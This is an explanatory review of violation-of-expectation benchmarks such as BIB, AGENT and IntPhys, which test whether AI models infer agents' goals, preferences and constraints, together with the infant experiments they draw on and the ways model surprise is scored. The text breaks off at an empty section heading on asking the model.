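# Violation-of-expectation tests for whether AI models infer agents' goals and constraints

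## What a violation-of-expectation test is

A violation-of-expectation test shows an observer (an infant, an adult or an AI model) two possible outcomes and records which one surprises it more, to measure what the observer expected. Developmental psychologists devised the method in the 1980s for infants, who cannot answer questions. Machine-learning researchers adopted it in 2018 to test whether AI models had learned simple physics. In 2021 they began using it to test whether models can infer the goals and constraints of an agent, meaning the person, puppet or moving shape whose behaviour appears in the videos.

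### One trial from start to finish

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the two main sets of agent tests for AI models, and its first task shows the method in its simplest form. The observer looks down on a flat grid that holds a small moving shape and two objects, say a red one and a blue one. The shape travels from the same starting place to the red object eight times in a row, and the red object is in roughly the same spot each time. Then the two objects swap places. The shape now either takes a new path to the red object or follows the old path to the old spot, where the blue object now sits. An observer who thinks the shape's goal is to reach the red object will find the second outcome surprising.

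The eight opening videos are the familiarization, and the final video is the test trial, which has two versions with the same layout. In the expected outcome, the agent's behaviour fits the goal it has shown so far, and in the unexpected outcome it does not. The opening trials of such a test can supply the information that makes one outcome surprising (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024, *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*). Here, an observer who had not seen the eight trips would have no reason to expect the agent to choose red over blue.

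Comparing outcomes requires a numerical measure of surprise. Smith, Mei and colleagues explain in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* that adults can rate how surprising each video is, while infants' surprise is measured by how long they look. A model's surprise score is usually based on the difference between what it predicted and what the video shows. The model gets a pair right if the unexpected outcome has the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

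*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind such scores for physics videos, that if a model's predictions capture real physical principles, plausible videos should get lower surprise scores than implausible ones. A correct ranking doesn't prove that the model has captured those principles, because it may rank two videos correctly for a different reason. Much of the design of these tests is meant to rule out other reasons.

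### Appearance against cause

In the trial with the red object, the unexpected outcome looks much more like familiarization than the expected one does, because the path and end point are the same and only the object there has changed. Gandhi and colleagues usually arranged their pairs this way. An observer that only compares how each new video looks with the earlier ones will find the expected outcome more surprising, while an observer that has inferred the goal will find the unexpected outcome more surprising.

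This shows how an observer fails, which ordinary predictive accuracy does not. A score well below 50% suggests that the observer has a definite but mistaken expectation. One of the first models that Gandhi and colleagues tried got only about a quarter of the preference pairs right, because it had learned the location the agent went to rather than the object. Scores near 50% are harder to interpret, because the model may have had no expectation at all or may have relied on a shortcut, such as "agents go to the nearer object", that is right about half the time.

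Appearance and cause don't conflict as directly in every pair of videos. In *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), the other main benchmark, the objects change places in only half of the test videos about preferences. An observer that expected the agent to return to the same location would be right in the other half, so those videos have to be combined with the rest to test whether an observer infers preferences.

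Infant researchers also use this arrangement because babies look longer at anything new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies covering 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, and measured the effects of visual novelty and unexpectedness in the same experiments. The infants looked about 1.7 seconds longer at a new-looking but sensible event than at the last familiarization event, and about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the sensible one. Different factors predicted the two effects. For instance, the response to unexpected events was smaller in studies of older infants, while the response to visual novelty was larger in studies that repeated the familiarization event until the infants' interest dropped. These results count against the idea that "surprise" in these studies is only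 a reaction to visual change, although the signs of publication bias were mixed and the pooled figure for surprise may be somewhat too high.

Psychologists still dispute the method. Paulus (2022) argues that it rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant research should leave it behind, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Part of the dispute is about what looking time means, which does not apply to a model whose prediction error an experimenter can compute directly. The other part does apply, because a large prediction error, like a long look, may be a response to something other than the violation the experimenter intended. A single pair of videos rules out only the alternative explanations that its designers thought of. Margoni and colleagues, who defend the method, insist that a positive result proves little until researchers have examined the plausible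 alternatives.

### Goals, preferences, constraints and efficiency

A goal is the state of affairs an agent acts to bring about. In these videos, it is nearly always reaching a particular object. A preference is an agent's lasting tendency to choose one object over another. An agent that goes once to a lone red object reveals a goal. If it goes to the red object eight times when a blue one is also available, that is evidence of a preference. Some of BIB's test trials introduce a new agent. Because preferences belong to individuals, the observer should have little or no expectation about which object the new agent will choose.

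A constraint is a feature of the setting, such as a wall, that makes some actions impossible or harder. In some BIB trials, solid barriers enclose the agent's preferred object. It should then not be surprising if the agent goes to the other object, though the same move would be surprising without the barriers.

An action is efficient if it reaches a goal with as little effort as the constraints allow, so an observer has to consider both the goal and the constraints to judge it. For example, jumping over a wall may be the most efficient way for a shape to reach a ball, but the same jump is inefficient once the wall is removed.

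Shu and colleagues connect these ideas through a single rule: a rational agent chooses the plan with the greatest reward after subtracting its cost. The rule also lets an observer work backwards from an agent's behaviour to its preferences and constraints. If an agent climbs a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up at a medium-sized obstacle in front of another, it evidently values the first object more. If the agent jumps while passing behind a screen that hides the ground, there is probably an obstacle there, assuming agents do not waste effort. Such an obstacle is an unobserved constraint, which the observer can infer only from the jump.

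Predicting a movement is therefore different from inferring its cause. If the red object stood in the upper left corner throughout familiarization, "it goes to the upper left" and "it goes to the red object" predict all eight videos equally well. More videos of the same kind would not separate the two rules, because their predictions differ only when the setting changes. Shu and colleagues distinguish AGENT on this basis from earlier computer-vision work on human behaviour, which had mostly classified or forecast patterns of motion.

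### Observers that cannot be questioned

The method began as a way to test what infants understand without relying on their hand skills. Jean Piaget had observed that infants under eight or nine months usually fail to search for an object after watching someone hide it, and he concluded that they could not represent hidden objects at all. Margoni and colleagues recount how others came to suspect that clumsiness might explain the failure. In 1985 Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman measured how long infants looked instead of whether they searched. They repeatedly showed infants aged five and a half months a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, and then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen completed its full swing, as if through the box, than when it stopped at 120 degrees. Because the infants were already familiar with the full swing, a preference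 for novelty would have made them look longer at the shorter one.

Networks that predict video take in frames and output further frames, so, like infants, they cannot state what they have inferred about an agent. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) adapted the infant method to machine vision. It requires only that a system return one number per video for how plausible the video is. Hand-built programs and trained networks can both do this, and researchers can compare their scores with people's ratings of the same videos.

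Asking a language model about a story is a different kind of test. In the best-known example, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the toy to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she comes back. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes versions of this children's test that researchers have turned into text for AI systems. To pass a text version, a model must understand the wording and give the right answer in words. The text also divides the scene into named people, things and actions for the model, whereas a video shows only moving shapes.

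The question about Sally also concerns a false belief, whereas BIB and AGENT cover goals, preferences and constraints but not false beliefs. Success at one kind of test does not guarantee success at the other. Riochet and colleagues note that a question-answering system might have superb physical understanding, as measured by its prediction errors, and still fail to connect it with language. They compare their benchmark to unit testing in software, which checks one component at a time and shows little about how well the whole program runs.

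### From physics tests to agent tests

Violation-of-expectation tests of AI models covered physics before they covered agents. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) credits researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with showing that the method used with infants could score networks trained on videos of simple scenes. Riochet and colleagues released the IntPhys benchmark the same year. Its videos cover three principles: objects do not pop in and out of existence, keep their shape, and move along continuous paths.

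IntPhys closely matches the appearance of its possible and impossible films. In one set of four films, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two objects. Two of the films are possible and two are impossible, but the two pairs contain exactly the same frames and differ only in their order. Riochet and colleagues compare films instead of simply reporting prediction error because, they explain, the raw error depends on image resolution and penalises a model that tracks every object correctly but gets a texture wrong.

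In 2019 Smith and colleagues introduced ADEPT, a model that converts video into rough object shapes and simulates how they should move, along with eight test scenarios from developmental psychology. They kept scenes like those in the tests out of the training videos, reasoning that infants never see such scenes in everyday life. A later physics test, *IntPhys 2* (2025), by Bordes and colleagues, adds moving cameras and more varied scenes.

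The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded and organised the work through a program called Machine Common Sense. DARPA's *MCS* page describes two strategies, one to build systems that learn from experience, as a child does, about objects, agents and places, and another to build systems that read the Web and answer questions. Gunning's 2018 paper sketched the program and proposed that models built under the first strategy should give a "measurable VOE signal" so that they could be compared directly with children. It listed milestones for the first 18 months of life, including understanding that agents have goals and preferences and act efficiently.

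IntPhys was the program's first evaluation. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes further tests built by a team of evaluators. On one continuity task, every AI system they evaluated was more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than to call an implausible scene plausible. Comparing the two videos in a pair is less affected by that bias, since a model that rates every video implausible can still rate one as less plausible than the other.

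### ToMnet and the two agent benchmarks

The right prediction about an agent depends on what that particular agent did before, so a test about agents has to include that history. A physics test doesn't need this, because a falling ball has no history that matters. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network to predict agents' behavior from their past behavior. They named it ToMnet, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others.

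ToMnet has three parts. The first turns each recording of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers, then adds the lists into a single vector that describes the agent. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third uses both summaries and the current state of the scene to output probabilities for the agent's next step and for the object it will eventually take. Training adjusts all three parts together over many different agents, so the vector comes to hold the information from an agent's past episodes that helps predict its behaviour. The network stores what agents have in common, such as walking around walls, in its connection weights.

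The agents in one experiment moved about an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects and paid a small penalty for every step. Rabinowitz and colleagues never required ToMnet to work out those rewards, yet when they restricted the vector to two numbers, the vector's position was enough to identify an agent's favourite object. They then gave a fifth of the agents a very high penalty for each step, so those agents usually took the closest object. If an agent had made a long detour to a distant object in one past episode, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet's prediction leaned towards whatever was nearby. ToMnet was right to treat the two cases differently, because only the long detour is good evidence of a preference.

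ToMnet's result had two weaknesses as evidence of goal inference. First, the model needed far more training than an infant could get. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that it took 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and an infant would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to match that. Second, as Gandhi and colleagues note, the training and test episodes came from the same distribution, so good predictions may reflect either an abstract grasp of goals or a thorough knowledge of one family of grids.

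BIB and AGENT, both published in 2021 with support from Machine Common Sense, test that ambiguity. Each includes models based on ToMnet, which treat familiarization as the past episodes and the test trial as the current one. BIB uses flat grids seen from above, and its training videos teach separately the skills that the test trials require in combination. A model sees agents cross the grid to a single object, and agents choose between two nearby objects, but never sees an agent cross the grid to the object it prefers. AGENT uses three-dimensional animations with ramps, gaps and walls, and leaves whole types of trial out of training to test whether a model can handle them.

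## The infant experiments behind the machine tests

BIB's first task, in which a red and a blue object trade places, follows the design of psychologist Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment. Most of the other scenes in BIB and AGENT come from five more infant studies, published between 1995 and 2017. Each of the six studies tests whether infants infer something about the agent or follow a simpler rule, so what it established depends on which rule it excluded.

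### Reaching for an object

In Woodward's experiment, infants watched a small stage with two toys, which *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) describes as a bear and a ball. An arm reached in and grasped the same toy repeatedly until the infants lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the toys behind a screen, and the arm took either a new path to the old toy or the old path to the new toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy. If they had learned only the movement, they should have looked longer at the new path.

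A moving arm might also just draw attention to whichever toy it touches. To check this, Woodward showed other nine-month-olds an inanimate object touching the toy, and they did not respond the same way. Many laboratories have since repeated the main finding. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that it extends to displays in which the whole agent moves to the object, as the shapes in BIB do. The expectation seems to develop between three and five months. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up without help, look equally at the two outcomes.

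Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, accepts the finding but thinks it does not show that infants understand goals. Infants may connect a grasping hand with the thing it grasps without understanding that the hand moved in order to get it. The choice is also ambiguous, since someone who always takes the bear may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball, and swapping the toys does not show which.

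A 2005 variation by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon suggests that infants do treat the approach as a choice. They showed infants of five and a half months an agent that repeatedly approached the only object present, then added a second object for the test. This time, the infants did not look longer when the agent approached the new object. If they had merely linked the agent with the first object, they should have looked longer even though they had initially seen only one object.

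It is less clear what infants will accept as an agent. Guajardo and Woodward, in *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, found that a glove on the hand removed the effect at both 7 and 12 months. This fits what Király and colleagues call the "narrow scope" view, that infants of six to nine months attribute goals only to highly familiar actions such as grasping. On that view, young infants should not attribute goals to animated shapes, the agents in BIB and AGENT. However, in several of the experiments below, infants of nine months and older responded to balls and circles on a screen as if the shapes had goals.

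### Whose goal it is

Buresh and Woodward (2007), in *Infants track action goals within and across agents*, tested whether infants who repeatedly see a person pick up the bear learn about that person's goal or only that the bear is the toy people take. Infants looked longer at a reach for the other toy when the same person appeared in familiarization and test, but not when a second person took over for the test. They had apparently attached the goal to the first person and not to the toy.

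The result with the new person is harder to interpret because the infants showed no difference. They may have had no expectation about what the second person would choose, which is the sensible response. But they might also have been so interested in an unfamiliar person that they paid little attention to the toys. The same ambiguity affects any test in which the right answer is to expect nothing in particular.

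### Means and ends

People often have to act on one thing to get another, so the first object a person touches may not be their goal. Csibra describes an experiment on this that Woodward and Jessica Sommerville published in 2000. Twelve-month-olds saw two transparent boxes, each with a different toy inside. A hand touched one box, opened it and grasped the toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys, and the hand touched either the same box as before, now holding the other toy, or the other box, now holding the original toy. The infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before.

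A second group saw the same hand movements, but the toys sat in front of the boxes instead of inside them, so opening a box didn't help the hand get the toy. These infants formed no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch next, and even looked slightly longer when it touched the other box. Both groups had the same opportunity to associate each box with the toy the hand grasped after touching it, so that association alone can't explain the first group's expectation.

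Sommerville and Woodward later used a toy resting on a cloth, in the 2005 study from which BIB took its scenes about tools. The actor pulled the cloth to bring the toy within reach. Twelve-month-olds treated the toy as the goal of the pull. Ten-month-olds who were good at getting a toy this way themselves attended to the actor's toy, while less skilled ten-month-olds attended to the cloth. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, notes that young infants who are strong enough to pull a blanket often fail to do so when a toy they want is sitting on it, and that infants of that age also fail to see what another person's pull is for. This parallel doesn't establish that practice produces the understanding, since the skill and the understanding could both depend on a third ability that matures at around the same time.

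### The needless jump

In the best-known of these experiments, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*) showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a block to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the block. In one test trial the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

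The infants looked significantly longer at the jump, although it was more similar than the straight path to what they had seen during familiarization. Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* reports that the straight path did not revive their interest at all, even though they had never seen it. A 1999 follow-up found the same pattern in nine-month-olds but not in six-month-olds.

To rule out the possibility that infants simply like watching jumps, the experimenters showed another group the same jump with the block behind the small circle, where it was not in the way, so the jump served no purpose. These infants then looked equally long at the same two test trials. Both groups had seen the same amount of jumping, so neither a liking for jumps nor familiarity with them explains why only the first group looked longer at one trial than the other.

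This control did not rule out another simple explanation. In each of the early displays, the efficient route was also the shortest, so infants might expect agents to take the shortest path without having any concept of effort. The psychologist Paul Harris raised this objection, and Gergely describes the study that he and his colleagues designed to answer it. A rectangle crawled like a worm towards a circle on the far side of a wall. It had to pass through a single gap, which was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze. In the test trials, the wall had a narrow gap on the direct route and a wide one that required a detour. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap, which suggests that they expected it to take the longer but easier route.

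The comparison group's result in the same study is harder to reconcile with Gergely's account. These infants had first seen the rectangle squeeze through the narrow gap even though it could have gone around the wall. At test they showed the opposite pattern and looked longer at the easy detour. On Gergely's account, infants cannot make sense of an action that takes needless effort as a means to a goal, so these infants should have formed no expectation, like those who saw the circle jump with the block behind it. Gergely suggests that they either decided this particular rectangle was inclined to squeeze or assumed that it had a good reason they had missed. Both explanations are possible, but he proposed them after seeing the result, and a theory that allows such explanations is hard to test with another display of the same kind.

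### Filling in what is hidden

If infants relate an action to its goal and the constraints on it, they should be able to work out any one of the three from the other two. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, tested this by hiding the goal in one experiment and the constraint in another.

In the first, a large ball followed a small one. The small ball went through a gap between two barriers and left the screen. The large ball, too big for the gap, went around the barriers and left in the same direction. The infants never saw it catch the small ball. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it followed through the gap. Another group saw the area the balls had moved into, where the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer if the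 large ball rolled past the small one than if it stopped beside it.

Infants may simply find a ball that keeps going more interesting than one that stops. Wagner and Carey, in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, repeated this part of the experiment while controlling for the amount of motion in the two endings. They tested 20 infants on the chase and added a comparison group that saw the same endings after a beginning that was not a chase. Csibra counts their study as a successful replication.

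In the second experiment, a ball jumped on its way to another ball while a screen hid the ground beneath the jump. Removing the screen revealed either an obstacle or empty space. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the empty space, but nine-month-olds did not. Empty ground violates no law of physics, so knowledge about objects cannot explain the older infants' response. They must have expected an obstacle because of how the ball had moved. AGENT's trials with unobserved constraints use the same idea. However, the infants could have learned from everyday life that jumps and obstacles go together, which is simpler than reasoning about efficiency and would produce the same result.

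### How much a goal is worth

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants can tell how much an agent values a goal as well as what the goal is. In their first experiment, a round agent responded to two other characters, one at a time. Each character jumped and made a noise, and when the agent set off towards it, a barrier fell in the way. To reach one character, the agent jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a tall one. It therefore reached each character, and gave up on each, equally often. In the test trials, the agent stood on level ground midway between the two characters and approached one.

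Infants looked longer when the agent approached the character it had made less effort to reach. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and then with gaps in the ground, to vary the physical signs of effort.

| What made the action costly | Infants | Looking time, agent chose the lower-value target | Looking time, agent chose the higher-value target | What the design controlled for |
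|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | Number of visits and their duration |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | Distance and speed |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | Upward movement |

Individually, the three results are only moderately strong. The first experiment did not specify the direction of the difference in advance (p = 0.019). The second and third used one-tailed tests (p = 0.015 and 0.018), but Liu and colleagues had predicted the direction of both and preregistered the third. Across all 80 infants, the effect is clear (p < 0.001). They also compared computer models of the infants' behaviour. The model that combined abstract costs and rewards accounted for all of the findings, unlike those that used only costs, only rewards or particular visible cues.

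Two doubts remain about what the infants were tracking. In all three experiments, the agent's preferred target appeared with the larger barriers, steeper ramps or wider gaps, so an infant could pass by associating larger obstacles with the preferred target. The third experiment may also have conveyed danger instead of effort, because the infants first saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants think of cost as felt effort or physical work, and whether they count risk as a cost.

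The results limit how much an infant's own experience can explain. Ten-month-olds cannot jump over barriers or across gaps, so they had not learned from doing these actions how much effort they require. They may still have generalised from lifting their arms or keeping their balance, or learned by watching others.

### Goals with and without minds

Infants could pass all six tests in one of two ways. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) introduces the difference with an old joke. When asked why the chicken crossed the road, one can answer "to get to the other side", which names an outcome, or "it wanted to be on the other side", which names a state of the chicken's mind.

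Csibra and Gergely think one-year-olds give only the first kind of answer. On this view, which they call the teleological stance, infants relate an action to a future state of the world and to the physical constraints of the scene. They treat the future state as the goal only if the action is an efficient way to bring it about under those constraints. They don't have to suppose that the agent wants or knows anything.

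On the mentalistic reading, infants treat the agent's goals as desires and the constraints on it as beliefs. They suppose that the small circle wants to touch the large one, believes that the block is solid and decides to jump. Csibra observes that both readings make the same predictions in all of these displays, because when the agent sees the scene correctly, infants should expect the same action whether they reason about the block or about the agent's belief about it. He prefers the simpler account, which doesn't require infants to attribute mental states, and suggests that in their second year they begin to combine this way of reasoning with an understanding of other minds.

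Part of his evidence comes from people with autism, who attribute goals to moving shapes much as other people do, although many have severe difficulty attributing mental states. This suggests that one ability can be intact while the other is impaired, but findings from older children and adults are only indirect evidence of how a one-year-old interprets a jumping circle.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues challenges the teleological account more than the earlier ones do. In the jump study, infants could see both the goal and the block. Here they had to infer how much the round character values the triangle, keep that value attached to that character, and use it in a setting where the obstacles were gone. Such a value functions much like a desire, and Liu and colleagues describe infants as working back from agents' actions to "the causes inside their minds". A defender of the teleological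 account could reply that infants attach a rank to each goal without representing it as anything in the agent's head, and the looking times don't rule this out.

Beliefs are easier to separate from facts than desires are from goals, because an agent can believe something false, as Sally does about her toy. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds look longer when an agent searches somewhere that does not match her false belief. The finding is among the most disputed in the field, but if it were secure, it would show that infants attribute beliefs by early in the second year.

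### What a long look can mean

All of these conclusions depend on interpreting a longer look as a sign of surprise. Liu, Lydic and Mei (2024) describe a disagreement over whether infants look longer because an event violates their expectations of objects and people or because some feature of the stimulus holds their attention.

Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues against the method by comparing it with simpler uses of looking time. If an infant is shown two pictures and looks more at one, the experimenter can conclude fairly directly that the infant can tell them apart. If the infant loses interest in one picture and then looks longer again when shown a second, the same conclusion also requires an assumption about memory. Violation-of-expectation tests require still more assumptions, because neither test event is identical to the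 familiarization event. The experimenter has to judge which one an infant will find more novel, and in a scene full of objects and movements, nobody knows in advance which features the infant has noticed.

The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Infants usually look longer at what is new, but they sometimes look longer at what is familiar, and a common explanation is that they have not finished taking it in. This is a particular problem for the agent experiments, because the unexpected outcome usually looks more familiar than the expected one. An infant who has not yet seen enough of the jumping circle might look longer at another jump even without finding it unexpected.

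The control groups provide the best evidence against the familiarity explanation. Infants who saw the circle jump with the block behind it were as familiar with jumping as the others, yet they did not look longer at the jump. Similarly, the infants who saw toys in front of the boxes did not look longer, despite equal familiarity. For familiarity to explain the results, moving the block or the toy would have to change how quickly infants take in the display, and by the right amount. Nobody can rule that out for every experiment, but it is a much more specific claim than that infants sometimes prefer familiar things.

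Earlier critics such as Marshall Haith and Cecilia Heyes proposed that low-level perceptual features could explain many of the findings. Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, answer that such critics look at one experiment at a time and invent a different perceptual explanation for each. They think it simpler to suppose that infants have the expectation that all the experiments point to. They also cite controls that keep the perceptual change but remove its meaning. In an experiment by Kibbe and Alan Leslie, six-month-olds looked longer when a doll's face went behind a screen and a ball came out. They did not look longer when the face was upside down, although the visual change was just as great.

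Their argument is strongest where many different displays test the same expectation, as with the solidity of objects. It is weaker for the hidden obstacle or the value of a goal, where the evidence comes from a few displays by closely connected research groups. Paulus's doubts about complicated scenes also still apply. He notes that in the false-belief study, a 15-month-old had to work out what an actor in a visor could see, and interpret a reach into a box as a search for the toy, although the actor never took the toy out. The infant also had to pay no special attention to boxes and a toy slice of watermelon that moved on their own.

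Measures other than looking time can help, because a quirk of looking time should not also show up in how infants handle objects. Stahl and Kibbe describe experiments in which infants saw a toy apparently violate physics and then played with it. Infants tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float. If the experimenter revealed a hole in the wall that explained how the toy got through, infants lost their special interest in it. Brain recordings of infants who saw one doll where there should have been two showed activity associated with detecting errors.

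That evidence mostly concerns objects. For agents, the closest equivalent is an imitation study by Gergely and colleagues, in which fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light box by touching it with her forehead. When her hands lay free on the table, 69% of the infants later used their own heads. When she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, only a minority did, and the others could use their hands. The infants seem to have taken the adult's constraint into account, and no one measured looking time. Their behaviour supports the claim that infants consider efficiency, but it doesn't show that the infants in any particular looking-time study were doing so.

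Margoni and colleagues also warn against being sceptical before seeing the evidence. This is reasonable advice for the six source experiments, which differ a good deal in how many alternative explanations they exclude. Zettersten (2022) points out that researchers have no worked-out account of how looking time depends on what an infant thinks, a gap that controls and larger samples do not fill by themselves. Without such an account, researchers can conclude from a five-second difference in looking time that infants distinguished two events, but can conclude little about how strong the infants' expectation was.

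### Which findings have held up

Replications give different answers for different claims, and some of the largest did not measure looking time at all.

The evidence on looking time is fairly good for simple goals. Researchers have replicated Woodward's result many times, and the meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues, which included published and unpublished studies, supports the method in general. But an average across studies doesn't show that any one of them is reliable, so it is weaker evidence for the results with the hidden obstacle or the needless jump.

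The evidence that infants understand false beliefs is mixed. Stahl and Kibbe cite twelve published reports that support such understanding and six that found no sign of it or found the opposite. Some studies measured how long children looked after an event, some recorded where they looked in anticipation of it, and others observed whether they helped a mistaken adult. A two-laboratory study published in 2021 tried to repeat a well-known anticipatory-looking experiment and did not reproduce the original finding. Stahl and Kibbe suggest that some of the failed replications changed the original procedure in ways that mattered, but they allow that some of the original effects may not be real.

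Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Publication standards in infancy research*, looked for signs of selective analysis in 15 violation-of-expectation studies of false belief. The distribution of their p-values gave no indication that researchers had adjusted their analyses to reach significance. But the review raised concerns about how accurately the studies had measured attention, and it found no agreement on how to set up the trials, though such choices can unintentionally change a result.

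The largest test of infants' social understanding so far used yet another measure, infants' choice between two characters. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, tried to replicate a famous finding that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. The results, published in late 2024, covered 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months at 37 laboratories. After watching the videos, the infants chose a character, usually by reaching, and 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. This counts against the idea that young infants reliably favour helpers. The study does not directly test whether they infer goals, since an infant could understand what both characters were doing and like them equally.

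## How a model's surprise is scored

Researchers can measure an infant's surprise by looking time, whatever the infant is watching. Researchers testing a model have to build a measure from its outputs, and they have done this in at least six ways. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same videos, depending on the measure.

### Errors in frames, actions and paths

The simplest measure, which requires only video, is the error in predicting the next frame. The model predicts this frame from the familiarization videos and part of the test video. Its surprise is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. Gandhi and colleagues scored one of their baselines (the comparison models published with a benchmark) this way, on frames shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

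Its drawback is that it counts every pixel equally, though most have nothing to do with the agent. One cell of BIB's 10-by-10 grid takes up 1% of the picture. So little changes between frames that copying the previous one gives a small error. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) extended BIB to scenes with several interacting agents. The average squared difference between successive frames was 0.0026, compared with an error of 0.00055 for the trained model.

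Gandhi and colleagues' other baselines predicted only how far the agent would move next, horizontally and vertically. Their prediction error measures only the agent's movement, but computing it requires first extracting the agent's position from the video.

Squared error also works poorly when an agent could reasonably do either of two things. Suppose it is equally likely to step one unit left or one unit right. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is no movement, halfway between the two steps. Either step then gives an error of 1, while standing still, which the agent never does, gives an error of 0. Some of the video baseline's predictions were similarly split, with a blurred copy of the agent near the object it was less likely to choose.

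Both models that Shu and colleagues tested on AGENT predict the agent's whole path from the opening scene, and the surprise score is the distance between the predicted path and the actual path. One, a planning-based model, averages this distance over many possibilities for what the agent values, giving more weight to the more likely ones. To score a path, a model needs the positions of the agent, objects and obstacles, and Shu and colleagues supplied the true positions in the main experiments.

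If a model predicts one step at a time, its error may rise only briefly when the agent turns towards the blue object. After the turn, the model may predict that the agent will keep going that way, and the error then falls within a few frames. A model that predicted a path to the red object at the start can't revise its prediction after the turn.

Path scoring also changes what AGENT's trials with unobserved constraints test. An infant who watches a ball jump behind a screen has to infer the obstacle from the jump. For the models, Shu and colleagues removed the screen from the scene description and fitted a curve through the hidden part of the path. The model then predicted a path through the uncovered scene, so its score measures whether the jump fits the obstacle. This is easier than inferring from the jump what is behind the screen.

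### Errors in learned features

Some video models predict a compressed description of the coming frames instead of their pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested one called V-JEPA. One of its networks, the encoder, turns frames into lists of numbers called features. Another network predicts the features of frames it has not been given. The surprise at time t is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

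S(t) = ‖predicted features − actual features‖₁

Training encourages the encoder to keep what is predictable and drop the rest, such as fine texture, so irrelevant detail should affect the score less than it affects pixel error. But the encoder may also drop something the test depends on. If the features did not distinguish the red object from the blue one, the model could not detect a violated preference. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) addresses a related risk in a video transformer built for BIB. Such networks may fail to distinguish between agents, so Hein and Diepold also trained theirs to reconstruct the next frame, which improved its results on tasks that depend on shape and colour.

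### Probabilities and beliefs

If a model gives a probability for each possible next step, its surprise can be scored as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An outcome with a probability of 0.95 then scores 0.05, one with 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with 0.05 scores 3.0. This solves the problem of the agent that may go left or right, since both steps get a moderate score and standing still gets a very high one.

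Hein and Diepold use a score of this kind. Their model estimates how likely the agent is to be in each of 441 squares next. Gandhi and colleagues similarly used the likelihood of the agent's actions to score a baseline trained on recorded behaviour and rewards. These scores depend heavily on how the model handles rare events, which is a weakness because few models can estimate very small probabilities well. Lowering a probability from 0.001 to 0.00001, for example, adds 4.6 to the score.

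A belief-change score measures how much the model's beliefs about the agent change during the test trial. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) combined two such measures, one for the agent's goal and one for its efficiency, with a score based on log probability. Scoring goals this way requires a model with explicit probabilities for them, which the BIB and AGENT neural networks lack. Belief change can also miss a violation. If there is only one object, the belief about the goal cannot change, even if the agent reaches the object in a strange way.

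### Asking the model

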